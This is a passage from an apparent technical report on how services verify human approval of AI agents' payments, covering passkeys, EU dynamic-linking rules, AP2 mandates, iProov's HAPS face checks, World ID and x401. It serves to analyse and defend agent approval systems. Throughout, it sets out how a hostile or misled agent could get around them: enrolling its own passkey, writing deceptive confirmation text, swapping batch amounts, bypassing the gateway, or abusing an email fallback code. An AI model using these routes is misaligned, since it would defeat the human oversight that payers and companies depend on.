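The company can defend itself by accepting only keys whose attestation traces back to a manufacturer it trusts. If a key has no attestation, or one signed only by the key itself, the company has no guarantee of how the authenticator behaves. A model number doesn't help, because without an attestation any software can report any model number.

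#### Who controls enrolment

Suppose Marta's agent works in a browser where she is logged in to the payment site. The agent opens her account settings and adds a passkey. If the site requires only the login for this, every approval the agent later signs with that passkey will verify as hers.

Attestation can't prevent this on its own because, as W3C points out, it can describe the authenticator without showing that it's the one the user meant to enrol. An attacker could use a genuine device of an approved model. Sites can also create a passkey without a new test of presence if the user agreed beforehand. This is convenient for logins, but a payment company that treats passkeys as proof of approval should avoid it.

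Kodathala and colleagues keep passkey enrolment closed by default. To add an account's first passkey, a person needs a one-time token sent through a separate channel, which the agent must not be able to access. A company could also require a signature from an existing passkey before it adds another.

An employer can control the process more tightly. In a W3C example, the employer posts the employee a security key that already holds a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately. If Marta's employer did this and registered the key with the payment company, the agent would have no chance to enrol its own key in place of hers. The payment company would then know which key her employer had assigned to her, but not who was using it.

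## Payments: European authentication rules and the Agent Payments Protocol

A site that puts the amount and payee into a passkey challenge usually does so by choice. But in the European Union, payment companies must tie the payer's authentication to both details, a requirement called dynamic linking. If Marta's payment server belongs to a regulated company there, an "accept" from her client alone will usually not be enough.

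### Dynamic linking

The Payment Services Directive, in the consolidated text at EUR-Lex (2025), requires strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. This means checking at least two of three things: something the person knows, something they have and something they are. A fingerprint on Marta's own phone can cover the last two.

For remote payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds four conditions. The official British copy, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets them out as follows:

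1. The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the payment company accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The code is whatever the check produces, such as a number from a banking app or a digital signature. A passkey's signature over a hash of the payment can meet the last three conditions. The company may accept each code only once.

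The first condition concerns what Marta knows. Article 5 also makes the company protect the integrity of the information on her screen. Another article of the regulation requires safeguards in case someone compromises a phone or computer that also runs other software. Together, these rules require something close to a trusted display and make the payment company responsible for it. But this legal duty doesn't produce evidence of what was on the screen, and the code, like a passkey's signature, doesn't show it either.

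Marta may prefer to approve all the month's invoices at once. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a query to the European Banking Authority, concerns the looser rule for batches, which requires the code to be specific to the total and to the named payees. If a batch pays 4,800 euros to Supplier A and 480 to Supplier B, an agent could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees, so a code that met only this minimum would remain valid. A careful company would hash every line of the batch.

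The regulation also has exemptions. For example, a payment company may skip strong authentication when the payee is on a list that the payer has already approved, or when a business uses a dedicated corporate payment system that regulators are satisfied is as secure.

### The next payments law

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states, approved its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The European Parliament still has to vote. Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report, says the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so the present rules should last until at least mid-2028. The European Commission's original proposal kept dynamic linking for remote payments (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2023)367*, 2023).

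Companies can skip strong authentication for a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), a payment that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement with the customer, such as a monthly subscription. *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that, under the Council's position, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request does not qualify, even though the customer isn't there. Marta could still give Supplier A itself a standing mandate to charge her company each month.

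### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version focused on purchases made when the person is present. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made when the person is absent. It assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

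The protocol defines five roles. In Marta's case, they could be:

- **Shopping agent:** her invoice agent.
- **Merchant:** Supplier A, which has to issue its invoice as a signed digital document.
- **Credential provider:** the payment company, which holds her company's card details.
- **Merchant payment processor:** the firm that handles card payments for Supplier A.
- **Trusted surface:** a wallet app on her phone, which shows her what she is approving and obtains her consent.

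Only the trusted surface must work without a language model. In every other role, ordinary code must still do the checking.

A mandate in this protocol is a signed statement of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and from which card. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that doesn't exist yet, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase.

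| Mandate | Who signs if Marta is present | Who signs if she is absent | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Not needed | Marta, beforehand | Supplier A |
| Closed checkout mandate | Marta | Her agent | Supplier A |
| Open payment mandate | Not needed | Marta, beforehand | Payment company, processor and possibly the card network |
| Closed payment mandate | Marta | Her agent | Payment company, processor and possibly the card network |

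Supplier A learns what the agent ordered, while the card network receives the amount, the payee and only a hash of the order. When AP2 runs inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a protocol for online shopping, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* places the payment mandate inside the payment token, so the mandate is sent with the payment.

A hash of a short, predictable invoice could reveal its contents, because the network could hash likely invoices until one matched. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to sign the order with a method that includes random data. The hash also covers that signature, so the network can't check a guess by hashing the invoice alone.

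### Approved on the spot

Suppose Marta is at her desk when Supplier A's invoice arrives. Let J be the signed invoice, H a hash function and k the private key that Marta's wallet app uses for her. Leaving out technical fields, the payment goes like this:

1. Supplier A signs J, which states the goods and the price of 4,800 euros, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the wallet app.
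3. The app shows Marta the purchase, checks her fingerprint and signs two statements:

   C = Sign(k, H(J))

   P = Sign(k, [H(J), Supplier A, 4,800 euros, company card])

4. The agent gives P, the payment mandate, to the payment company. The company verifies it and returns a token limited to this purchase.
5. The agent gives the token and C, the checkout mandate, to Supplier A. Supplier A checks that H(J) matches its current invoice and requests the payment.
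6. The processor checks that P belongs to the same invoice, and the money moves. Supplier A and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the agent changes the amount in P, the signature no longer verifies. If it tries to use P for another invoice, the hash H(J) no longer matches. An agent without access to the app's key can't produce either mandate itself.

Unlike a passkey authenticator, the wallet app receives the payment's details. AP2 makes the app responsible for showing Marta what the mandates contain.

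AP2's sample request to a wallet contains text for the confirmation screen, which gives the price as "USD 150.00", and the mandates, which give it as 15000 cents. The agent prepares both, so a hostile agent could write 480 euros in the screen text and 4,800 in the mandates. A careful wallet would compare the two or build the screen from the mandates alone, but the specification doesn't spell out such a check.

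The trusted surface can also be a part of the agent's own application that runs ordinary code without a model. This is riskier than using a separate phone if the agent can control the computer's screen.

### Paid in Marta's absence

Now suppose Marta expects the invoice but will be travelling when it arrives. On Monday, she asks the agent to pay Supplier A up to 5,000 euros by Friday. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits, and the wallet app shows them to her and signs them after checking her fingerprint. In simplified form, the open payment mandate is

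O = Sign(k, [Supplier A, at most 5,000 euros, by Friday, Kₐ])

where Kₐ is the agent's public key. It ties the mandate to this agent, so a thief who copies O can't use it.

The invoice for 4,800 euros arrives on Thursday. The agent signs the closed payment mandate with its own private key, kₐ:

P′ = Sign(kₐ, [H(J), Supplier A, 4,800 euros, company card, H(O)])

The payment company receives O and P′. It verifies the app's signature on O, uses Kₐ from O to verify P′, and checks that P′ contains the hash of O. Then it compares the payment with each limit, and it must refuse the payment if it doesn't recognise one of the limits. Supplier A checks the checkout mandates in the same way. Either can also return an error that brings Marta back to approve the purchase herself.

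The agent wrote the limits on Monday, based on its understanding of her request. If she asked for 500 euros and the agent wrote 5,000, the wallet app would show her 5,000, and she would have to notice the error.

Whether the forged invoice from the earlier example would pass depends on how the payment company recognises Supplier A. AP2's payee field has an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no account number, so the payment company needs its own reliable record of where Supplier A's money should go.

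Limits also need consistent units. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00. A developer could therefore write Marta's 5,000 euros as 500000 or as 5000.00. Software that treated 500000 as euros would raise her limit a hundredfold.

If Marta set a total budget of 10,000 euros a month across several suppliers, the payment company could enforce it only by keeping a running total of her agent's payments. AP2 makes the agent's software responsible for not reusing mandates meant for a single use. Payment companies may refuse a second use, but they don't have to. This is odd because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a prudent payment company would check for reuse itself.

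Marta may also change her mind on Tuesday. European payments law generally lets a payer withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable. AP2 says agents should offer a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't define how a person cancels one directly with the payment company. It recommends short expiry times instead, and its sample open mandates last one hour, whereas Marta's would have to last all week.

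### What each version proves

In the table below, the trusted surface is honest and only Marta can unlock it.

| Claim | Approved on the spot | Paid under Monday's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Some human was present | Supported | Supported for Monday only |
| That human was Marta | Supported, if the key was correctly linked to her | The same, for Monday only |
| Marta saw this request | Supported, if the app showed the mandates accurately | Not supported; she saw only the limits |
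| Her approval covers this payment alone | Supported | Not supported; it covers any payment within the limits |
| The payment company can hold her to it later | Supported by the signed mandates and receipts | Supported for the limits, and for this payment's place within them |

In the second version, the agent is designed to produce the final approval itself. This isn't deceptive, because the payment company can see that the agent signed the closed mandate and that Marta signed only the limits. The company can therefore tell a standing instruction from a fresh approval, as it could with the two flags in Ganesan's design.

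But "Marta signed" can be misleading in either version, because AP2 allows two ways of establishing trust in a mandate. In one, the mandate is signed with the key tied to a digital credential that an issuer, such as a bank, has already given Marta's wallet. In the other, called the trusted agent provider model, the company that supplies her agent signs with its own key after its app obtains her consent.

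The provider's signature shows that the provider says she agreed. AP2 forbids the provider to let the agent reach the signing key or use it without the trusted surface, but the payment company can't tell from the signature whether the provider complies. A faulty or dishonest provider could sign mandates in her name, much as the issuer could under Dalugoda's delegation tokens. The first four claims in the table then depend on the provider's word. The fifth does too in a dispute, when the provider may have an interest in showing that its agent did nothing wrong.

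The payment company can at least tell which model it is dealing with, because it has to look up the signing key. It could refuse mandates from agent providers or set lower limits for them. AP2 mentions a possible future model in which the payment company trusts a passkey directly.

Even after successful checks in a dispute, AP2's mandates are evidence only of what the app had to display to the user. AP2 overstates this when it says they can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

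### Do the mandates satisfy European law?

The on-the-spot version fits dynamic linking well because Marta sees the amount and payee, the signature is specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The payment company would still have to be satisfied that the wallet app performed strong authentication.

Monday's mandate doesn't fit these rules well. The invoice didn't exist when Marta gave her fingerprint, so she couldn't have known it would be for 4,800 euros, and her signature is specific only to a maximum amount. The agent's signature on Thursday is specific to the exact amount, but the agent isn't the payer and can't provide a fingerprint. On a plain reading, this payment needs a new authentication unless an exemption applies.

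An exemption may well apply. Marta could put Supplier A on her company's list of approved payees, or the company could use a corporate payment system that regulators accept. A consumer who tells an agent to buy shoes once the price drops would have fewer options, especially if the new regulation closes the merchant-initiated route. AP2 lets a bank or another party to the payment demand an extra check, which the person must complete on a trusted surface. In Europe, many purchases meant to happen while the person is absent may end with a notification on their phone.

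### Why payments are easier than other approvals

A payment's amount, currency, payee, card and date fit on a phone screen, and software can check whether an amount of 4,800 is below a limit of 5,000. It is much harder to write a limit for "tidy up the customer database" that a person and a program would understand in the same way. But a payment can satisfy every limit and still be a mistake, for example if a supplier sends the same invoice twice.

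Payments also have rules for unauthorised transactions, so the parties know what they might have to prove. If an agent deletes the wrong files, by contrast, the service and the user may have only a general contract.

The third advantage is shared infrastructure. Supplier A and Marta's payment company may never have dealt with each other, but a card network connects them and already handles disputes between its members. The network can also help distribute lists of trusted keys, while a small service that wants approval for a deletion would have to assemble its own.

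The same companies are now working on common standards through the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that develops passkey technology alongside W3C. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work in April. It says members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a group on how people delegate actions to agents and how agents authenticate themselves. A second group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is writing specifications for purchases that agents initiate. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists secure delegation, verifiable authorisation and trusted execution of transactions among its subjects.

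The payments group is starting from AP2, which Google donated, and Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard that lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and made it compatible with AP2. The group will evaluate and develop both, so AP2's present format may change before it becomes a FIDO standard.

### Who bears the loss

Under existing European law, who bears a loss depends mainly on whether the payer authorised the payment. The Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If Marta denies that she did, the payment company must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly, and a record that someone used her card does not necessarily prove that she consented. The company must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.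 If it didn't require strong authentication, the payer normally bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

An agent complicates this division, because Marta chose it and gave it some authority. If it pays 8,000 euros under her 5,000-euro mandate, she would have a strong argument for a refund, because AP2's checks should have blocked the payment and the signed limit is good evidence that she never agreed to it. If it pays 4,800 euros for a duplicate invoice, the payment falls within the mandate, so her company would probably have to recover the money from Supplier A.

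The case is harder if the agent wrote the wrong limit and Marta approved it without noticing. The payment company can show that she signed it. Her company might blame the agent's developer, but that claim would depend on their contract and on ordinary liability law. AP2 doesn't assign the loss in any of these cases. It is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use when setting their own rules.

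Banks and regulators have not settled the matter either. In November 2026, a panel at a US banking conference was still discussing who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer allowed. AP2's payment mandate could supply that information, but sharing it with the customer's bank is optional. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says payment companies must work out how to check, among other things, whether payments match the payer's instructions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

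Marta's company may also have less protection than a consumer. The directive lets business customers and payment companies agree to set aside its rules on proof and sharing losses, although member states may give very small firms the same protection as consumers. The contract could therefore require Marta's company to prove that it never authorised the 8,000 euros, and for that it would need its own copy of the signed mandate.

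## The Human Approval and Presence Specification

If Jonas knows the PIN to Marta's phone, he can approve a payment with her passkey, and the payment company will receive a valid signature. A face check would probably stop him. iProov, a British company that sells face checks, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) on 17 September 2026 to connect such checks to the actions of AI agents. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a proposed protocol that binds a provider's assertion that a person was present and gave approval to a machine-readable action.

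The provider is the company that runs the check. The evidence therefore comes from a third party that vouches for Marta, whereas with a passkey it comes from a key on her own device.

iProov has an obvious interest in the idea. In March, iProov (2026) reported more than a million verifications a day, and agents that need a face check for each important action would add to that number.

### What exists so far

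Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) describes a release containing procedural rules, test vectors and a partial reference implementation in the programming language Rust. iProov put them on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies use and change the code. iProov calls the specification experimental.

Test vectors are sample inputs with their correct outputs. They help developers catch errors such as the number-format mismatch that Kodathala and colleagues found. Developers can use them to check that software follows the rules, but not that a person was in front of the camera.

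In its September announcement, iProov (2026) invited scrutiny and independent implementations. Five weeks later, iProov (2026) launched an approval service that it calls the first to comply with HAPS. This is the company's own assessment, since it wrote both the specification and the service. The service integrates with agentgateway, a gateway for agent traffic, and Cerbos, which sells software for access policies. As of early December, there appears to be no published independent test of the protocol or the service, no second provider, and no named customer.

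### The invoice at the gateway

Software has traditionally either allowed or denied requests. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, points out that companies have always had human approvals as well, but used to handle them in a separate process. Agents need these approvals more often and faster, so a gateway must also be able to hold a request.

Cerbos' *AI gateway authorization* describes an arrangement in which a gateway establishes who is calling and policy software decides what that caller may do. Suppose Marta's company sends all its agent's calls through this kind of gateway, and its policy requires a person's approval for payments above 1,000 euros. The simplified steps below show how an assertion like the one in HAPS could release such a payment. They don't use HAPS's own message format.

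1. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount, the payee and the account number.
2. The policy software finds that a person must approve. The gateway stores the action, A, and holds the call.
3. The gateway sends the provider A, a fresh challenge n and the name of the person who may approve.
4. The provider contacts Marta on her phone, shows her the payment, checks her face and asks for her decision.
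5. If she approves, the provider signs a statement:

   S = Sign(kₚ, [H(A), n, Marta, approved, t])

Here kₚ is the provider's private key, H is a hash function and t is an expiry time.
6. The gateway checks S and sends the stored call to the payment server.

Step 4 includes a presence check and an approval, which a careless design could merge. The camera can establish that Marta was there, but she still has to make a decision. If the app treated a successful face check as approval, she might approve 4,800 euros while believing she was logging in. Gervais (2026) likewise argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks should establish presence and link a deliberate approval to a specific action.

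Before it releases the payment, the gateway should confirm that:

- the signature is valid and comes from a provider the company accepts;
- H(A) matches the action it stored;
- n is the challenge it issued for this action, and no earlier approval has used it;
- t has not passed;
- Marta has the authority to approve this amount;
- the decision is an approval and not a refusal.

Other proposals have detailed rules for reusing an authorisation. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF internet draft, makes an authorisation permanently unusable once somebody has used or refused it, and bars whoever starts an action from approving it. An agent could still request the same payment after each refusal until Marta gave in, so a gateway should also limit repeated requests.

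A short expiry time reduces the risk that the invoice changes or that someone pays it another way before the approval arrives, but it gives Marta less time to find her phone and pass the check. The gateway also needs to record S as used before it sends the payment. If it waited for a reply before recording S and the connection failed, it might send the payment twice.

All of this assumes the agent has to use the gateway. HARP, a separate proposal for human authorisation, warns that its model "collapses" if an agent can bypass the component that enforces decisions. An agent with its own login to the payment server could bypass the gateway. Marta's company can prevent this by giving the payment credentials only to the gateway.

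The payment company learns nothing from the exchange unless the gateway forwards S. With S and the provider's public key, it could repeat most of the checks itself. It would then have to decide whether it trusts a provider that Marta's company chose.

### What the signature leaves to trust

| Claim | What the gateway can verify | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider issued the statement | The signature | That nobody else can use the provider's key |
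| The statement covers this payment | The hash of the stored action | That the gateway carries out the stored action |
| The approval is fresh and unused | The challenge, the expiry time and its own records | Its own clock and records |
| A live person was present | Nothing directly | The provider's face check |
| That person was Marta | Nothing directly | The provider's match and her original enrolment |
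| Marta saw the amount and payee | Nothing directly | The software that drew the screen |
| Marta approved | Only that the provider says so | The provider's app and records |

The cryptography protects the provider's statement from changes by the agent, the gateway or anyone else in between, but it doesn't ensure that the statement is true. A dishonest provider, or an intruder with its key, could sign approvals that Marta never gave. AP2 has the same weakness when the company behind an agent signs mandates for its users. The weakness may be worse here because one provider's key could cover the employees of many companies, whereas a stolen passkey affects one account.

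The IETF draft instead splits trust between the person, who approves with their own key, and a directory, which confirms whose key it is. The directory could still attach Marta's name to the wrong key. The August version, IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), also distinguishes between an issuer's assertion that an event occurred and a person's approval of one exact action before it happens. HAPS ties the assertion to the action, but the provider still makes that assertion. For very large payments, a company could require both a passkey signature and a face check, so that a forger would need Marta's key as well as the provider's.

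The provider also needs to know the details of the action to show Marta what she is approving. If the gateway sent only H(A), the provider would learn little about the company's payments but couldn't show her the amount. If the gateway sends the whole action, the provider can display it on her phone, outside the agent's reach, but also learns whom the company pays and how much.

### How the face check works

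An iProov brochure describes the company's Flashmark method. The phone's screen lights the user's face with a single-use sequence of colours while the camera records the reflection. The software then checks that the face matches a trusted picture of the person, that it reflects light as real skin does, and that the colours appear in the right order.

The colour sequence serves the same purpose as a challenge in a digital signature, since a video of Marta from yesterday would show yesterday's colours. Unless the provider derives the colours from the 4,800-euro payment, only the provider's systems link the recording to that payment.

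In a presentation attack, an attacker holds a photograph, a mask or another screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the software a forged video in place of the camera's picture. Injection is the greater concern with agents, because software that controls a device could try it from anywhere, without a physical mask. The software might need only a few pictures of Marta from the company website to produce a deepfake, an artificial video of her face. To pass, the deepfake would have to show the right reflections as the colours changed.

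iProov has independent test results on this point. iProov (2025) reported that Ingenium Biometrics, an accredited laboratory, had tested its technology against CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for detecting injection attacks, and that it passed at the "High" level. The laboratory finished this work in September 2025. iProov (2026) later announced that it had also passed Ingenium's own Level 4, which involves a longer period of testing and more complex attacks. According to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*, the European specification will be the starting point for an international one.

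These announcements give a pass but no error rate, and the number of attempts matters. Suppose a laboratory makes N independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/N. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. That may be acceptable if an attacker gets one try, but not if an agent can make hundreds. The tests also used the attacks available in 2025, and the tools for making deepfakes keep improving.

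Ingenium tested iProov's Dynamic Liveness. iProov's *Trust Services Practice Statement* (2026) describes Dynamic Liveness as a way of identifying people under the European Union's rules on electronic identity. It describes another check, Express Liveness, for people whom a service already knows, such as someone signing a document remotely. Marta's approval looks more like this second use. A customer should ask which check the approval service runs, since a result for one may not apply to the other.

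Biometrics companies also help write the tests. For example, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) lists an editor from iProov alongside editors from Clarkson University and Amazon. This is normal for technical standards, and the companies have useful expertise, but their involvement is a good reason to want full results from outside laboratories.

### When the check rejects the right person

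Any face check needs a threshold for how close a match must be. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine users but accepts fewer impostors.

In a British government catalogue, Digital Marketplace's *iProov Face Verifier* gives iProov's own "in-production results" as above 98% on iPhones and above 95% in web browsers. The entry dates from April 2024 or earlier. If these figures are the shares of checks that succeed, up to 2% and 5% fail. Suppose Marta approves 30 payments a month and the failures are independent. At those upper limits, her chance of at least one failure in a month would be

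1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

on an iPhone and

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

in a browser. In practice, failures probably cluster. Someone who works in poor light or has an old camera may fail repeatedly, while a colleague almost never does. Some recorded failures may also be impostors or people who gave up, so the rate for genuine users could be lower.

The company needs another way to approve payments when the face check fails, and attackers will look for it. If the alternative is a code sent by email and the agent can read Marta's mailbox, the agent only has to let the face check fail and then use the code to approve the payment itself. Approval from a second authorised employee who passes their own check would be much safer, though slower.

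### Privacy, access and time

If Marta's face data leaks, she can't change her face the way she could change a password. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. An employer may also find it hard to rely on consent, because an employee who has to approve invoices may not feel free to refuse to provide the data.

According to the privacy notice for iProov's own app, a check can collect face imagery, a timestamp, the phone's model and identifier, motion sensor readings, camera details and, if requested, the user's location. iProov describes the device and sensor data as not personal, which is debatable for a device identifier stored alongside someone's face. If Marta had to pass a check for every invoice, the provider could build a detailed record of her working day. Deleting the images quickly would reduce the risk, but it would also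 leave an investigator with only the provider's statement if she later denied an approval.

Some people can't easily use a face check. A blind user may struggle to position the camera, and others may cover their faces for religious reasons or react badly to flashing colours. iProov says in its catalogue entry that its interface meets recognised accessibility standards, and in its brochure that Flashmark can also check a palm. An employer would still need an equally secure option for people who can't use either check.

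The delay depends more on the person than on the computer. If finding the phone, reading the payment and passing the check took Marta 20 seconds, 30 invoices a month would take her ten minutes. That is manageable for a bookkeeper at her desk, but waiting for a person to pass each check would defeat the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

### Is a face check worth it?

The case for the specification is strongest where a company needs to know which person approved. Nametag's *AI can act. You should authorize* argues that anyone with access to an approval channel can confirm a request, so an ordinary approval shows that someone was present but not who it was. The argument is sound, although Nametag sells a competing identity check.

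iProov's wider argument is about accountability. iProov (2026) says governance should ensure that a human actually made a judgement, that others know who it was and that this person can answer for it. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents* reports the company's three conditions for effective oversight: the right person with the necessary authority, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity. A face check mainly helps with identity and the record. Marta's authority comes from her employer, and the context depends on what the screen shows her and whether she reads it.

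Some testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. A face check would have confirmed that they were present, but it wouldn't have made them notice the problem. It might make people take an approval more seriously or become another routine step, but nobody appears to have tested this with agents.

A match also can't show that Marta is acting freely, because a fraudster could be on the phone telling her what to approve. Veriff, another identity company, now sells *Presence Verification* (2026) as a way to verify that someone is present and acting "without external influence". External influence is much harder to detect than a fake face, because a frightened or deceived person may look ordinary on camera.

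For most of Marta's invoices, a passkey tied to one device gives the company enough evidence and intrudes less on her privacy than a face check would. A face check makes more sense when a payment is unusually large, a supplier's bank account has changed, or someone has just enrolled a new passkey in her name. If the bank account has changed, the company should also call the supplier on a number it already has, because Marta could pass every check and still approve a payment to a criminal.

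## World ID and x401: credentials that show a person is involved

A face check on every invoice gives a provider a lot of information about Marta, and many services need much less. A ticket shop that wants to stop one buyer's agents from taking every seat only needs to know that each buyer is a different person. Proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is a unique human without revealing who they are.

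The best-known system is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a company OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has new integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and others but has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

### How World ID works

To enrol, Marta would visit an Orb, a device that scans her irises. World checks that she hasn't enrolled before, then issues a credential, which she keeps in the World app. Some people can use a national identity document instead, but as of October 2026 this covered only 17 countries, according to Breckenridge and colleagues. To detect duplicates, World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so it needs a single worldwide registry.

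Dock, a digital credentials company, explains that the credential represents membership of that registry without identifying the member. When a service requests proof, the app sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of the credential itself. This lets the service verify that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

An older description of the protocol, republished by WorldDAO, shows how this can limit each person to one use. Let s be a secret key in Marta's app and H a hash function. The service names itself and an action, such as "claim free trial", which gives a context

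e = H(service, action)

The app then computes a value called a nullifier,

N = H(s, e)

and proves that it did so correctly with the key of someone in the registry. If Marta claims a second free trial, e is the same, so N is the same and the service can refuse. At another service e is different, so N is different too, and the two services can't match their records. The app can also include a message in the proof, called a signal, so that the proof is valid only for that message.

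In this older version, a person could by default verify only once per action, according to Worldcoin's *Technical Reference*. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, made nullifiers single-use and replaced single-device credentials with accounts that work across several devices, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes.

World has two products that bring this credential to AI agents. They do very different things, although both could be advertised as putting a human behind an agent.

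### AgentKit: a person behind the agent

In March 2026, World launched a beta of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

Marta would first register her agent's wallet, which holds a signing key and has a public address, in AgentBook. AgentBook is a register on World's blockchain that links wallet addresses to verified humans. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, describes registration as a one-time transaction that requires an Orb check. From then on, the agent signs its own messages with the wallet's key, and a service can look up the address in AgentBook.

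This is useful for setting limits. If Marta registers 100 agents, a service can treat them as one customer and give them one shared allowance.

The credential can't serve as approval of an invoice. Marta may have registered the wallet in March, but the agent can sign requests in October without her. Its signature on a request to pay 48,000 euros to Supplier B would be just as valid as one on a request to pay the genuine invoice. The product is meant to enable delegation, so World doesn't present it as a safeguard against delegation.

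Browserbase also points out that one wallet can handle both payments and identity. This is convenient, but anyone who copied the wallet's key would get the agent's money and its link to a verified human.

### The human-in-the-loop package

World's other product asks a person for a fresh proof before a particular action. It is a software package that developers add to an agent, and its instructions, Worldcoin's *Human in the loop*, use the example of booking a flight. Applied to Marta's invoice, version 0.2.1 would work like this:

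1. The agent calls an approval tool and supplies a summary, such as "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A".
2. The package pauses the agent and sends Marta's browser a return address and an action string, which identifies this approval.
3. The page opens a World ID request, and Marta confirms it in the World app.
4. The page sends the resulting proof to the return address.
5. The package has World's server verify the proof, then hands it to the agent.
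6. The agent calls the payment tool.

The action string must be different each time, so nobody can reuse a proof from an earlier approval. By default, the string is the identifier of the agent's call to the approval tool, so it doesn't contain the amount or the payee. Developers can compute their own string instead, and a comment in the sample code suggests including a hash of the tool's input. If that input contained the exact payment rather than just a summary, the proof would be tied to the payment much as a passkey signature is.

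The move from step 5 to step 6 is a weak point. In the flight example, the agent asks for approval because of its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The instructions don't describe the booking tool checking for a proof. An agent that ignored its prompt, or was misled by a malicious invoice, might skip the approval and pay. A careful developer would make the payment tool refuse any call that lacks a valid proof for the same payment.

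The package also doesn't show that Marta herself approved the invoice, because any World ID holder who completes the request produces a valid proof. The action string is new each time, and so is the nullifier, so the payment company can't tell whether the same person approved this invoice and the last one.

#### What the person sees

Breckenridge and colleagues object that Marta never sees the payment on a trusted display. The software that runs the agent displays the payment details on her computer, and the World app shows a description that the agent wrote. The proof doesn't cover this description. A hostile agent could write "Confirm that you are human" and obtain a valid proof for a payment of 48,000 euros.

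World's older documentation supports the objection. In a sample request that Worldcoin published, the description is an optional text field, separate from the action and the signal that the proof covers.

The World app has some protections, but a service can't always tell whether they were in use:

- By default, Marta confirms with a tap on the screen, which other software on the phone may be able to imitate.
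- The app can compare a live selfie with the picture from her enrolment. However, the agent's platform has to request this check, and the proof doesn't record whether it took place.
- The app can add a signature from a key in the phone's hardware, which World attests belongs to a genuine app on a genuine device. This is optional, so a service has to insist on it.

A draft World specification would have the hardware key also sign whether a biometric check took place. If a service required that signature, Breckenridge and colleagues think the app could meet even their strict standard for human approval, but only for actions registered with World. This judgment is generous to World, because registration covers a kind of action and not each message. For example, World could register "pay an invoice" without the amount and payee. The app's code is not public, so they relied on World's documentation,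 developer tools and simulator.

At the time of the examination, World had an unreleased revision of the package that replaces the proof with an ordinary World ID login. This wouldn't answer the objection, because the login doesn't show Marta the payment either. It might help the payment company recognise her, since according to Worldcoin's older documentation, a World ID login returns an identifier specific to one application. But the company would still need something that ties her approval to the 4,800 euros.

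### x401: the service chooses what to ask for

The identity company Proof launched the x401 protocol on 25 June 2026. It lets a service decide what information to request and which credentials to accept, whereas World decides what a World ID shows. The name refers to the numbered status codes that web servers send with their replies. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and Buchner (2026), in *Introducing x401*, argues that the web never got an equivalent for identity.

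The specification, Proof's *x401*, is still a draft. Its reviewers include people from OpenAI, Okta and Visa, and at least one other company, Zetrix, has specified how its wallet for agents will support the protocol. In version 0.2.0, Marta's payment could go as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment to the company's web address.
2. The company refuses it and returns a header called `PROOF-REQUEST`. This contains a signed request that lists the acceptable credentials and the facts the company needs, along with a challenge and an expiry time.
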